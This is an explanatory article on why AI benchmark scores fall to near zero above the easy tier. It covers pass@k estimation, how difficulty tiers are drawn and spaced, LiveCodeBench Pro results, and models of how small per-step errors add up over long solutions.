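# Sharp difficulty cliffs in AI benchmarks: why scores fall to near zero beyond the easy tier, and what that shows about generalisation

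## What a difficulty cliff is and how to read one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system shows a difficulty cliff when it solves a substantial share of a test's easy problems but none or almost none in the next difficulty tier. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text to continue a passage and can therefore answer questions and write computer code. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five such models on 80 programming problems in obscure programming languages, and the best run solved 9 of the 20 easy problems and none of the other 60.

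A drop like that is relevant to generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems, but the scores alone don't establish its cause. The system may only be able to reproduce solutions it has seen often, or it may not be good enough yet, in which case a later system could solve the harder problems. The test's design and grading can also produce the same scores.

### What a benchmark measures

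A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one of its examples, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Researchers care about the phenomenon but observe only the metric, which may not reflect it accurately. For example, a model can reason correctly through a word problem and lose the point because it wrote the answer in the wrong format.

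An item is a single problem in a benchmark. A difficulty tier is a group of items with the same difficulty label, such as easy, medium or hard.

Under all-or-nothing grading, a problem counts only if every part of the answer is correct. Programming problems usually come with several unit tests, short checks that run the program on a known input and compare its output with the expected one. A program that passes five of six tests scores zero. Such strict grading is normal. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score, while only 20.9% used metrics with partial credit.

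### Attempts and test conditions

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, of course. Researchers draw n samples from the model, count the c samples that succeed, and estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard estimator for a single problem:

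pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly picked samples contain no success. With ten samples, one success and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its problems. Putting c/n in place of p in the simpler formula would give 41% on the same data, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

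*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator works only if the n samples are independent draws from the model and n is reasonably large relative to k. The value of n must also be the number of attempts. Some evaluators have used the number of unit tests instead, which gives a result with no clear meaning.

Repeated attempts matter for cliffs because a very small chance of success and no chance usually look the same on one attempt. One of the sample problems that Chen and colleagues print has a success rate of 0.005 per attempt. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39%. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem. All 200 would fail about 37% of the time, giving an estimated success rate of exactly zero for a problem that the model can solve.

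The researcher also decides what a model may use. A harness is the software around a model that lets it run code, edit files, use tools and retry. A model that can run its program, read the error message and correct the mistake has a large advantage over one that can't run its program. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent (a model that acts through such software) means testing the model and the harness together. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. The researcher can encourage it, forbid it or cap its length.

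A problem is out of distribution if it is unlike the material a model was trained on. Outsiders cannot check this directly for most commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training data. Sharma and Chopra instead use the number of public code repositories in each programming language as a proxy. This is reasonable, but it means they can only infer how far out of distribution a problem is.

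### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20, and two invented systems each solve nine of them.

| Tier | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Medium | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Hard | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Extra hard | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Whole benchmark | 11.25% | 11.25% |

The two systems are tied on a leaderboard. If System A's nine successes had fallen at random among the 80 problems, the chance of all nine landing in the easy tier would be less than one in a million. Whatever the difficulty labels measure strongly affects whether System A solves a problem, but it seems not to affect System B, whose successes are spread about as evenly as possible across the tiers.

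So the two need different explanations. The explanation for System A should be something that gets worse from tier to tier. Harder problems may need longer solutions, with more places to make a mistake, or ideas that were rare in its training. The explanation for System B should be something that affects every tier. It may garble the output format most of the time, or it may have met a handful of the problems during training and be unable to solve the rest. The difficulty labels may also make sense for people but not match what is hard for this system. Fixing the output format might raise System B's scores in all four tiers at once. The same fix is unlikely to help System A, because a formatting fault alone would be unlikely to leave nearly half of the easy problems correct and make all the others wrong.

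*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this. If s(z) is a system's chance of solving a problem of difficulty z, the benchmark score is the average of s(z) over the difficulties of the problems in the benchmark. The score therefore depends on both the system's success curve and the difficulties the designers chose. If they added 80 more easy problems and System A kept solving 45% of easy problems, its score would rise to about 28%, while System B's would rise by less than two points.

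The same ambiguity affects progress over time. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a general rise in ability, which lifts success at every difficulty level, from an extra gain on hard problems. Either one raises the average. If a new version of System A solves 13 problems, four more than before, its overall score is the same whether those four are easy or extra hard, and only the tier scores show which.

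### A cliff or a steep slope

A difficulty cliff is a pattern in tier scores. It often doesn't require a step in the system's underlying success curve.

Exam researchers commonly describe success with a logistic curve, and Sun and colleagues apply the same model to AI benchmarks. If a system has ability θ and a problem has difficulty b, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. As problems get harder it declines smoothly, without a break anywhere. For a system with ability 0:

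| Difficulty of the problem | Chance of success | Expected number solved out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.03% | less than 0.01 |

A designer who writes three tiers of 20 problems at difficulties 0, 4 and 8 will most likely see the system solve about ten in the easy tier and none in the other two, which looks like a cliff. (The medium tier scores exactly zero 70% of the time.) With tiers at 0, 1 and 2, the same system would solve about ten, five and two, which is an ordinary slope. Three points are too few to show what the curve does between them.

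Wide spacing can also make real progress hard to see. If the system's ability rises from 0 to 1, its expected score in the medium tier of the widely spaced test rises only from 0.4 to 0.9 problems out of 20, so it could easily score zero again. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring problems, then in the worst case it falls entirely inside that gap, where the benchmark has no problems, and no amount of repeated sampling will reveal it.

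Some curves really are steep. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a 2026 paper on measuring AI propensities, uses a version of the formula with one more parameter, the problem's discrimination a, which is how well the problem separates stronger systems from weaker ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As a grows, the curve approaches a step. At a = 10, the system has a 99% chance of solving a problem half a unit below its ability, and less than a 1% chance of solving a problem half a unit above it.

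The obvious way to tell a step from a slope is to write problems of intermediate difficulty and see whether success rates on them are intermediate too. A statistical check can also help if enough tiers have scores above zero. Meng and colleagues estimate each model's ability from easy and medium problems only, hold that estimate fixed, and test whether results on hard problems differ from what it predicts. They were looking for unexpected gains, but the same comparison would detect an unexpected shortfall equally well. It is of little use on System A, where scores are zero in every tier but one, so curves of almost any steepness fit the data. This loss of information when a test is so hard that everyone scores near zero is called a floor effect.

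Grading can sharpen the drop further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a benchmark reports only whether an answer clears a threshold, a smooth change in answer quality can appear as a sudden change in the score. Thresholds do not explain every abrupt change. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers still fell into two separate clusters after the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error.

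### Two readings and their predictions

A difficulty cliff may mark a fundamental limit, meaning a failure that no amount of training, computation or tools would remove from a given kind of system. It may instead mark a capability gap, which better training, more computation, tools or a later model of the same kind can remove. Scores from one model on one day are consistent with both readings, so distinguishing them requires testing under different conditions, such as with more computation or added tools.

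| What changes | Prediction if the cliff is a fundamental limit | Prediction if the cliff is a capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Above the easy tier, pass@k stays at zero for every k | Where the chance per attempt is small but real, pass@k rises as k grows |
| Tools | The harder tiers stay at zero | Some harder problems become solvable, if the model lacked a means of checking or calculating |
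| Training | The easy tier fills up and the boundary stays put | With suitable training, success spreads to harder problems that were not in the training data |
| Model | Later models of the same kind stop at the same boundary | The boundary moves up or disappears |

One genuine solution to a problem above the boundary shows that the system's failure there was not a fundamental limit. Failures alone, however many, are consistent with either a fundamental limit or a capability gap, because some remedies may not close a gap. A model that has never learned the grammar of a programming language may fail a thousand times in a row and still succeed after a little training. Establishing a fundamental limit requires an argument about the kind of system, and ideally a proof.

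A model can also get a correct answer without being able to solve the problem. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time, so a rising pass@k is weak evidence of ability unless the answer is hard to guess. If the problem was in the training data, the model may be recalling a solution.

A claim of a limit also has to specify which system it applies to. Suppose a model cannot multiply two long numbers in its written answer but can do so with a calculator. The model with the calculator faces no fundamental limit on multiplication, but a narrower claim about what the model can do unaided could still be true. Changing one thing at a time helps identify what affects the scores, but published comparisons often fail to do this. Meng and colleagues note that newer models usually run in newer harnesses, which makes it difficult to tell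 which of the two caused higher scores on hard problems.

Scores near zero are sometimes caused by a faulty test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task. For instance, the instructions may leave out a file name that the grader expects, so a correct program fails. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each problem, a known answer that passes the grader, before interpreting the zeros.

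## How difficulty tiers are drawn, and why the spacing matters

Widely spaced tiers can make a smooth success curve look like a cliff, so it matters how designers decide which problems are hard. They use at least six methods. Five are based on people or the problem itself, and the sixth is based on the AI models' own failures.

### Labels that start from people or problems

The simplest method is to ask experts. For *LED-BENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people with engineering backgrounds label 377 questions about large engineering drawings by difficulty. A medium question depends on limited evidence, such as a few annotations, and a hard one requires combining information from several regions or views. Such labels are relative. *LED-BENCH* has no easy tier, and another team might call its medium questions hard. Experts may also misjudge what is difficult for a system that reads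 drawings very differently from the way they do.

Another way to set tiers is to use ratings from programming contests, which are more trustworthy than one person's opinion because they come from real attempts. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) bases its tiers on ratings from Codeforces, a leading contest site. Contestants and problems share one scale, called Elo, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. However, these ratings still describe what is hard for people working under a time limit. Some problems are hard for people mainly because they need a long piece of standard code, which a language model can write easily.

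Designers can also measure difficulty by the time an expert needs to complete a task. Time has a familiar unit, but a task can take long because it is tedious rather than difficult, and the figure depends on what the designers timed. The abstract of *AIDABench*, a 2026 benchmark of data-analysis tasks, gives one to two hours per question for experts with AI tools. Its methods section gives the same figure for a different job, annotating and validating a task.

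*AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sets its tiers by the number of steps in an expert's solution: up to 6 for easy, 7 to 12 for medium, and 13 or more for hard. That number depends on the route the expert chose and on what counts as a step. A model that writes code can filter a table, group its rows and average them in one line. All of a task's difficulty may also lie in a single step.

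Puzzle designers can set tiers by size, such as the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Size is precise and allows any number of tiers, but larger puzzles usually need longer written answers, so size can mix the difficulty of solving the puzzle with the difficulty of writing out a long answer.

### Labels based on what models fail

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 3,173 multiple-choice questions about the regions of France. It classed a question as easy if at least 80% of the models got it right, medium if 40–80% did, and hard if 10–40% did. This is a reasonable way to spread questions over a range, but it is circular as evidence about those 32 models, because their own answers defined the tiers and so their average score has to fall from one tier to the next. The tiers are better evidence about a model that wasn't used to set them, although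 a similar model will probably share some of the same weaknesses.

Ranking questions by how often models fail them also concentrates faulty questions among the hardest. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues sent the 190 questions that fewer than 10% of the models answered correctly back to human reviewers, who rejected 41 (22%), usually because the statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. In an earlier review of about a quarter of the generated questions, before any filtering, reviewers had judged only 7% incorrect.

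Some failures are also close to accidental. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on several wordings of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the median model answered 64% of the questions it had originally failed correctly in at least one other wording. A designer who labelled questions by a single attempt would have called all the questions the model originally failed hard.

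A related practice is to keep only questions that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, left out any question that a leading model could answer, and University of Sydney (2026) says this is why its first results differed so much from those of other benchmarks. A very low score at launch is therefore largely a result of how the questions were selected.

These labels can also go out of date quickly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, has a hard split of 51 tasks that its makers chose from model failures and expert audits. The best system solves 98.0% of them, and the split can't distinguish the top four systems. *BenchEvolver* (2026) examined 80 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that predates LiveCodeBench Pro, and found that leading models had saturated 57 of them.

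### LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro started with 584 problems released before 25 April 2025, taken from Codeforces and the main university and school programming competitions. Zheng and colleagues, a team that included olympiad medalists, collected the problems while the contests were running, before solutions appeared online. The models had to write C++ programs without running them.

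Problems rated up to 2000 are easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 are medium, and those above 3000 are hard. Hard problems defeat more than 99.9% of contestants. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, including these five:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
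| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |

All 20 models scored zero in the hard tier, but the cliff comes at different ratings for different models. Among OpenAI's models, o4-mini-high drops from about half to zero at a rating of 3000, while GPT-4.1 drops from about a quarter to zero at 2000. This is hard to reconcile with 3000 being a special boundary for language models. We would expect this pattern if weaker and stronger models had similar curves of score against difficulty, with the weaker models' curves falling at lower ratings.

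Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the rating of o4-mini-medium (the same model as o4-mini-high, with less reasoning) from 1793 to 2334, but its score in the hard tier stayed at zero. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high only three attempts, because each pass through the benchmark cost about $200, and it also scored zero in that tier. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. Zheng and colleagues conjectured that tools accounted for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. With a terminal, a model can check its answers against a slow but reliable program.

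To find out why the models failed, the medalists examined 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the people did, but 25 fewer in implementing it. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the examples printed in the problem statement, partly because people could run the examples before submitting and o3-mini could not.

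Scores by topic show a similar pattern. Models did well when a problem called for known techniques and worse when it depended on spotting something new, as in game theory, or on handling many special cases. Reasoning models had only a small advantage on the problems that needed a new observation. Zheng and colleagues asked whether current chain-of-thought methods were inherently limited on these problems, or whether better reasoning might eventually bring large gains. Their error counts cannot settle this for the hard tier, because they do not separate failures above 3000 from the rest.

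### Would a smooth curve give the same zeros?

The rating scale makes it possible to check how surprising the zeros were. Zheng and colleagues model the chance that a system with rating r solves a problem with rating d as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

This is the logistic curve with different units. One unit of ability or difficulty in the earlier formula equals about 174 rating points, so the 1,000 points between the two tier boundaries are a very wide gap of 5.8 units. The table shows the predictions for o4-mini-high, rated 2116, and for a system rated 2887.

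| Rating of the problem | System rated 2116 | System rated 2887 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 66% | 99% |
| 2500 | 10% | 90% |
| 3000 | 0.6% | 34% |
| 3500 | 0.03% | 3% |

Every score in the two lower tiers is a multiple of 1/71, which suggests that each tier score came from 71 problems. If the hard tier also had 71 problems, all rated at the boundary of 3000, a system rated 2116 would score zero about 65% of the time. Real hard problems are rated above the boundary, so a zero would be even more likely. Even with ten attempts, which raise its rating to 2334, o4-mini-medium has only a 2% chance of solving a problem rated 3000.

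This is decent evidence that spacing alone could have produced the cliff, but the curve fits the medium tier badly. If medium problems were spread evenly between 2000 and 3000, o4-mini-high, rated 2116, should have solved about 19% of them, but it solved 53.5%. The medium problems may cluster near the bottom of the tier, or the rating may be too low for this purpose because it includes many failures on easier problems. Zheng and colleagues do report an unusual number of compilation errors from o4-mini-high, and a rating of only about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program must exchange messages with the judge's program.

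A rating of about 2540 would match the medium score. The chance of solving a problem rated 3000 would then be 7%, so at least one success would be almost certain across 71 problems at that boundary. If the hard problems were rated 3300, a score of zero would still occur about 41% of the time. The zeros are therefore compatible with a smooth curve, but a steeper drop remains possible. Scores for narrow bands around 3000 would help distinguish the two.

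### Results since 2025

The 2025 scores are out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists ratings of 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is 771 points above the best in the original study.

By the formula, a system rated 2887 should solve about a third of problems rated 3000. But a system that solved every problem below 2900 and none above it would also get a rating around 2900, so the rating alone does not determine the hard-tier score. Laboratories do not always report that score. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, uses LiveCodeBench Pro but reports only the easy and medium splits.

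ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives indirect evidence from five contests of the International Collegiate Programming Contest from late 2025. Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems within eight attempts each, without tools, and reached gold-medal level in all five contests. These problems are not sorted into LiveCodeBench Pro's tiers, so the result doesn't give a success rate on problems rated above 3000. But this result and the jump in ratings together make a fixed boundary at 3000 look unlikely. The models of early 2025 were probably just too weak for the hard tier.

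### Two benchmarks without a cliff

On AIDABench, scores decline much more gradually. The benchmark has 603 tasks, most of which involve spreadsheets, and the model can write and run Python code. These are the best-of-three scores of the strongest and the weakest model overall:

| Model | Easy (up to 6 steps) | Medium (7–12) | Hard (13 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 71% | 51% |
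| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 64% | 44% | 12% |

Scores fall even less with difficulty on LED-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 11 models, scores 57% on medium questions and 48% on hard ones. The largest drop for any model is 12.9 points.

Much of the contrast with LiveCodeBench Pro could come from the spacing of the tiers. On the logistic curve, a fall from 84% to 51% means difficulty rose by 1.7 units, or about 290 rating points. The fall from 57% to 48% corresponds to fewer than 60 points. AIDABench would have a cliff if it had an extra tier 1,000 points above its easy one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be expected to solve about 2% of that tier.

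This comparison shows that narrow spacing could explain the gentle decline on AIDABench and LED-Bench, but not that it does. Codeforces ratings come from people's results, so they measure the distance between tiers independently of the models. For AIDABench and LED-Bench, the distances in rating points are calculated from the models' own scores, assuming that the same curve applies.

The test conditions differ too. AIDABench allows up to 20 rounds of running code, takes the best of three attempts, and gives partial credit for charts, which make up about a fifth of the tasks. Each of these could raise scores in the hard tier. LiveCodeBench Pro's main test allows one attempt and no tools.

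Strict grading is not enough to create a cliff, since LED-Bench uses all-or-nothing grading and has none. Its difficulty labels, which are based on how much evidence a question needs, may also miss much of what makes the questions hard. A lot of the difficulty evidently came from seeing the drawing properly. When Li and colleagues gave four models four overlapping, enlarged parts of each drawing in addition to the whole sheet, the average score rose from 36.4% to 49.3%, a gain as large as the biggest gap between medium and hard for any model.

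### Easy for people, hard for models

Tiers based on human difficulty are useful for models only to the extent that what is hard for people is also hard for models. Even in LiveCodeBench Pro, the match is imperfect. o4-mini-high performed at a rating of 2495 on problems that use a segment tree, an advanced data structure, but at 1923 on problems that use two pointers, a much simpler technique. Its raw success rate was higher on the two-pointer problems, 75% against 37%, but only because those problems were far easier for people.

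*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are simple for most people. In one, the test-taker looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, the test-taker names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answer 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a stricter score requires consistently correct answers across variants and repeated tries. On that score the same five models average 86%. Most of this decline is expected, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. But models able to win programming medals still make occasional mistakes on questions that people find trivial.

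Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. Question selection may have influenced this pattern. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the benchmark leans towards the weaknesses that those models had in mid-2026.

*HumanVQA* (2026) compares people and models on the same questions about images. On 518 of the questions, at least 85% of participants answered correctly. About half of those 518 were solved by all eleven strong models, and only two were missed by nine or more. Individual models therefore miss things that people see easily, but they seldom all miss the same thing. All eleven models also solved 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right.

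Models do fail the same items in more specialised tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 16% of items in each of three runs. For counting items, the share was 62%. If a designer put the counting items in the easy tier because people find counting easy, models would fail many of them there, and scores might even rise towards the harder tiers.

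When people and models find different problems hard, the drop in scores between tiers tends to be less sharp. If a tier that is hard for people includes problems that are easy for a model, the model will solve some of them and score above zero. The zero scores in LiveCodeBench Pro therefore suggest that the contest ratings, whatever their faults, did track something that made problems hard for the models of early 2025.

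## How small errors add up to sudden failure

Harder problems usually need longer solutions, and length alone can produce a difficulty cliff when grading is all-or-nothing. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps will do well on short problems and fail nearly all the long ones, even though it is equally reliable at every step.

### The simplest model

Suppose a solution has n steps, each step comes out right with probability s regardless of the others, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of getting the whole solution right is then

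P = s^n

The per-step error rate is 1 − s. This is what the formula gives for error rates of 1% and 0.1%:

| Steps in the solution | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

On a benchmark with tiers of 10, 100 and 500 steps, the first model would solve 90% of the easy tier and almost none of the hard tier.

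Solving for n gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level P: n = ln P / ln s. Success falls to 50% at 69 steps for the first model and at 693 for the second. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The second model leads by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which looks like stagnation, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

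With a constant error rate, accumulated errors can explain a cliff only if solutions get several times longer from one tier to the next. System A, the invented system from earlier, solved 9 of 20 easy problems and none of the other 60. If medium problems took twice as many steps as easy ones, then by the formula System A should solve 0.45², or about 20%, of them, and would have only a 1% chance of scoring zero in that tier. If they took five times as many steps, it should solve about 2%, and zero would be the most likely score. Anyone with the reference solutions can check whether the lengths differ that much.

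### Puzzles whose solutions double in length

In some puzzles, the number of steps grows very fast as the puzzle gets larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the top N − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

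| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | practically 0 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success, so both columns fall to near zero within a few disks. A tenfold lower error rate allows ten times as many moves, but that is only about 3.3 doublings, so the largest solvable puzzle grows by little more than three disks. Someone who tracked only that size would see it rise from six disks to nine and could easily conclude that models had reached a limit.

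The same improvement in error rate looks larger on a puzzle whose solutions lengthen more slowly as the puzzle grows. In Checkers Jumping, N red pieces and N blue pieces sit in a row with one empty cell between the two colours, and the player must swap the colours by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, so a tenfold lower error rate roughly triples the N that a model can handle.

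### Does accuracy per step stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without a chain of thought.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

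Accuracy also got worse from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the text alone does some of the damage. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, because a model trained to continue text plausibly tends to continue an error-filled record with more errors. In models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), length alone had almost no effect, but self-conditioning still lowered accuracy. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

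Self-conditioning cannot cause a model's first mistake, though, because it begins only after one. If a grader requires every step to be right, the model has already failed the problem by then. The effect matters more where a model could still notice its mistake and recover.

In a further experiment, Sinha and colleagues let the models reason at length and gave them many words in a single turn. They looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the s^n formula held exactly, these figures would correspond to one error in about 10,000, 1,900 and 540 steps. DeepSeek-V3, answering without a chain of thought, could not manage more than six words. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues say that their results describe current models and may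 change with training.

### A model with correlated errors

A second weakness of the s^n formula is that it assumes errors are independent. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) replaces that assumption with an account of where the errors come from.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that compute each new token with a mechanism called attention, which gives the earlier tokens different weights. Adding two long numbers by hand requires only one digit from each number and a carry at any moment. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that a model also puts a little weight on the irrelevant digits, and that the resulting disturbance grows with the length of the text. They make four assumptions:

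1. For a given task and prompt, a small transformer could reproduce the model's answers, and its parameters differ only slightly from those of a transformer that solves the task perfectly.
2. The difference between the internal outputs of these two transformers is an error vector. The model writes a wrong token when the length of this vector exceeds a threshold τ.
3. The largest error vector in a solution has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
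4. The variance grows with the length c of the task as v = σ²c^(2α).

The accuracy a is then the chance that the squares of q normally distributed numbers add up to less than τ²:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The noise rate r = qσ²/τ² measures the typical size of the disturbance relative to the threshold, where q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The value of α is ½ if the disturbances from different tokens are independent, because they partly cancel out, and 1 if they all push the same way. Raju and Netrapalli fix α at 1 and fit r and q to the data.

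With q = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The next table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with an s^n curve that has the same value at length 100.

| Length c | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

If errors were independent, accuracy would fall from the first steps. If small disturbances instead do no harm until they grow large enough to change a token, accuracy stays close to 100% for a while and then drops steeply. Raju and Netrapalli found this plateau in their data and report that the independent-error formula fits badly. They expect errors to be correlated because the model uses the same attention parameters throughout, so a token it misrepresents early on keeps disturbing everything after it.

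Far beyond the drop, the order reverses, and the γ formula declines more slowly than s^n. When y is small, γ(x, y) is approximately y^x/x. Substituting x = q/2 and y = q/(2rc^(2α)) shows that accuracy declines in proportion to c^(−αq). (The paper's main text prints the exponent as −2αq, but its appendix agrees with −αq.) In the worked case accuracy is about 1/(rc²), so doubling the length divides it by four but squares s^n. A tier of 20 problems at length 1,600 would almost certainly score zero under either formula, so the difference shows up only in very large tests.

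### Evidence for the two-parameter formula

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fit the results well in nearly every case.

The Tower of Hanoi task was to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt included an explicit algorithm in which, for example, the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form determines which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. By the fitted formula, it falls to roughly 60% at c = 1/√r, which is about 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Gemini Flash and 115 for Gemini Pro. Because the prompt supplied a method, failure to find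 one cannot explain the collapse. The formula's good fit is weaker evidence on its own, because many S-shaped curves with two adjustable parameters would fit such a drop closely.

The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini Pro doing ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair and carry. With this prompt, Gemini Pro's accuracy followed the curve. That supports their explanation, but the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

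Other values of q are hard to interpret too. On one task, which repeatedly multiplies a number and adds another, q was 13.9 for Gemini Flash and 1.0 for Gemini Pro. The value of α is also uncertain. On average, ½ fits as well as 1, and Raju and Netrapalli prefer 1 because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. The formula describes well how accuracy falls with length on repetitive tasks, but the mechanism behind it is much less certain.

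If the model errs because it puts weight on irrelevant digits, labelling each digit should help it find the right one. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that a power of x marked each digit's place. In the fitted curves, the length at which accuracy is about 60% rose from roughly 7 digits to 16. Gemini Pro, a stronger model, reached 11 with the ordinary prompt.

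### Recovering from errors

All these formulas assume that mistakes are never corrected. But a model can check its work, as people do in long calculations. If checking corrects 90% of errors, an error rate of 1% becomes 0.1%, and the model can handle solutions ten times as long with the same chance of success. If checking gets more thorough as the task gets longer, the success rate need not fall with length at all.

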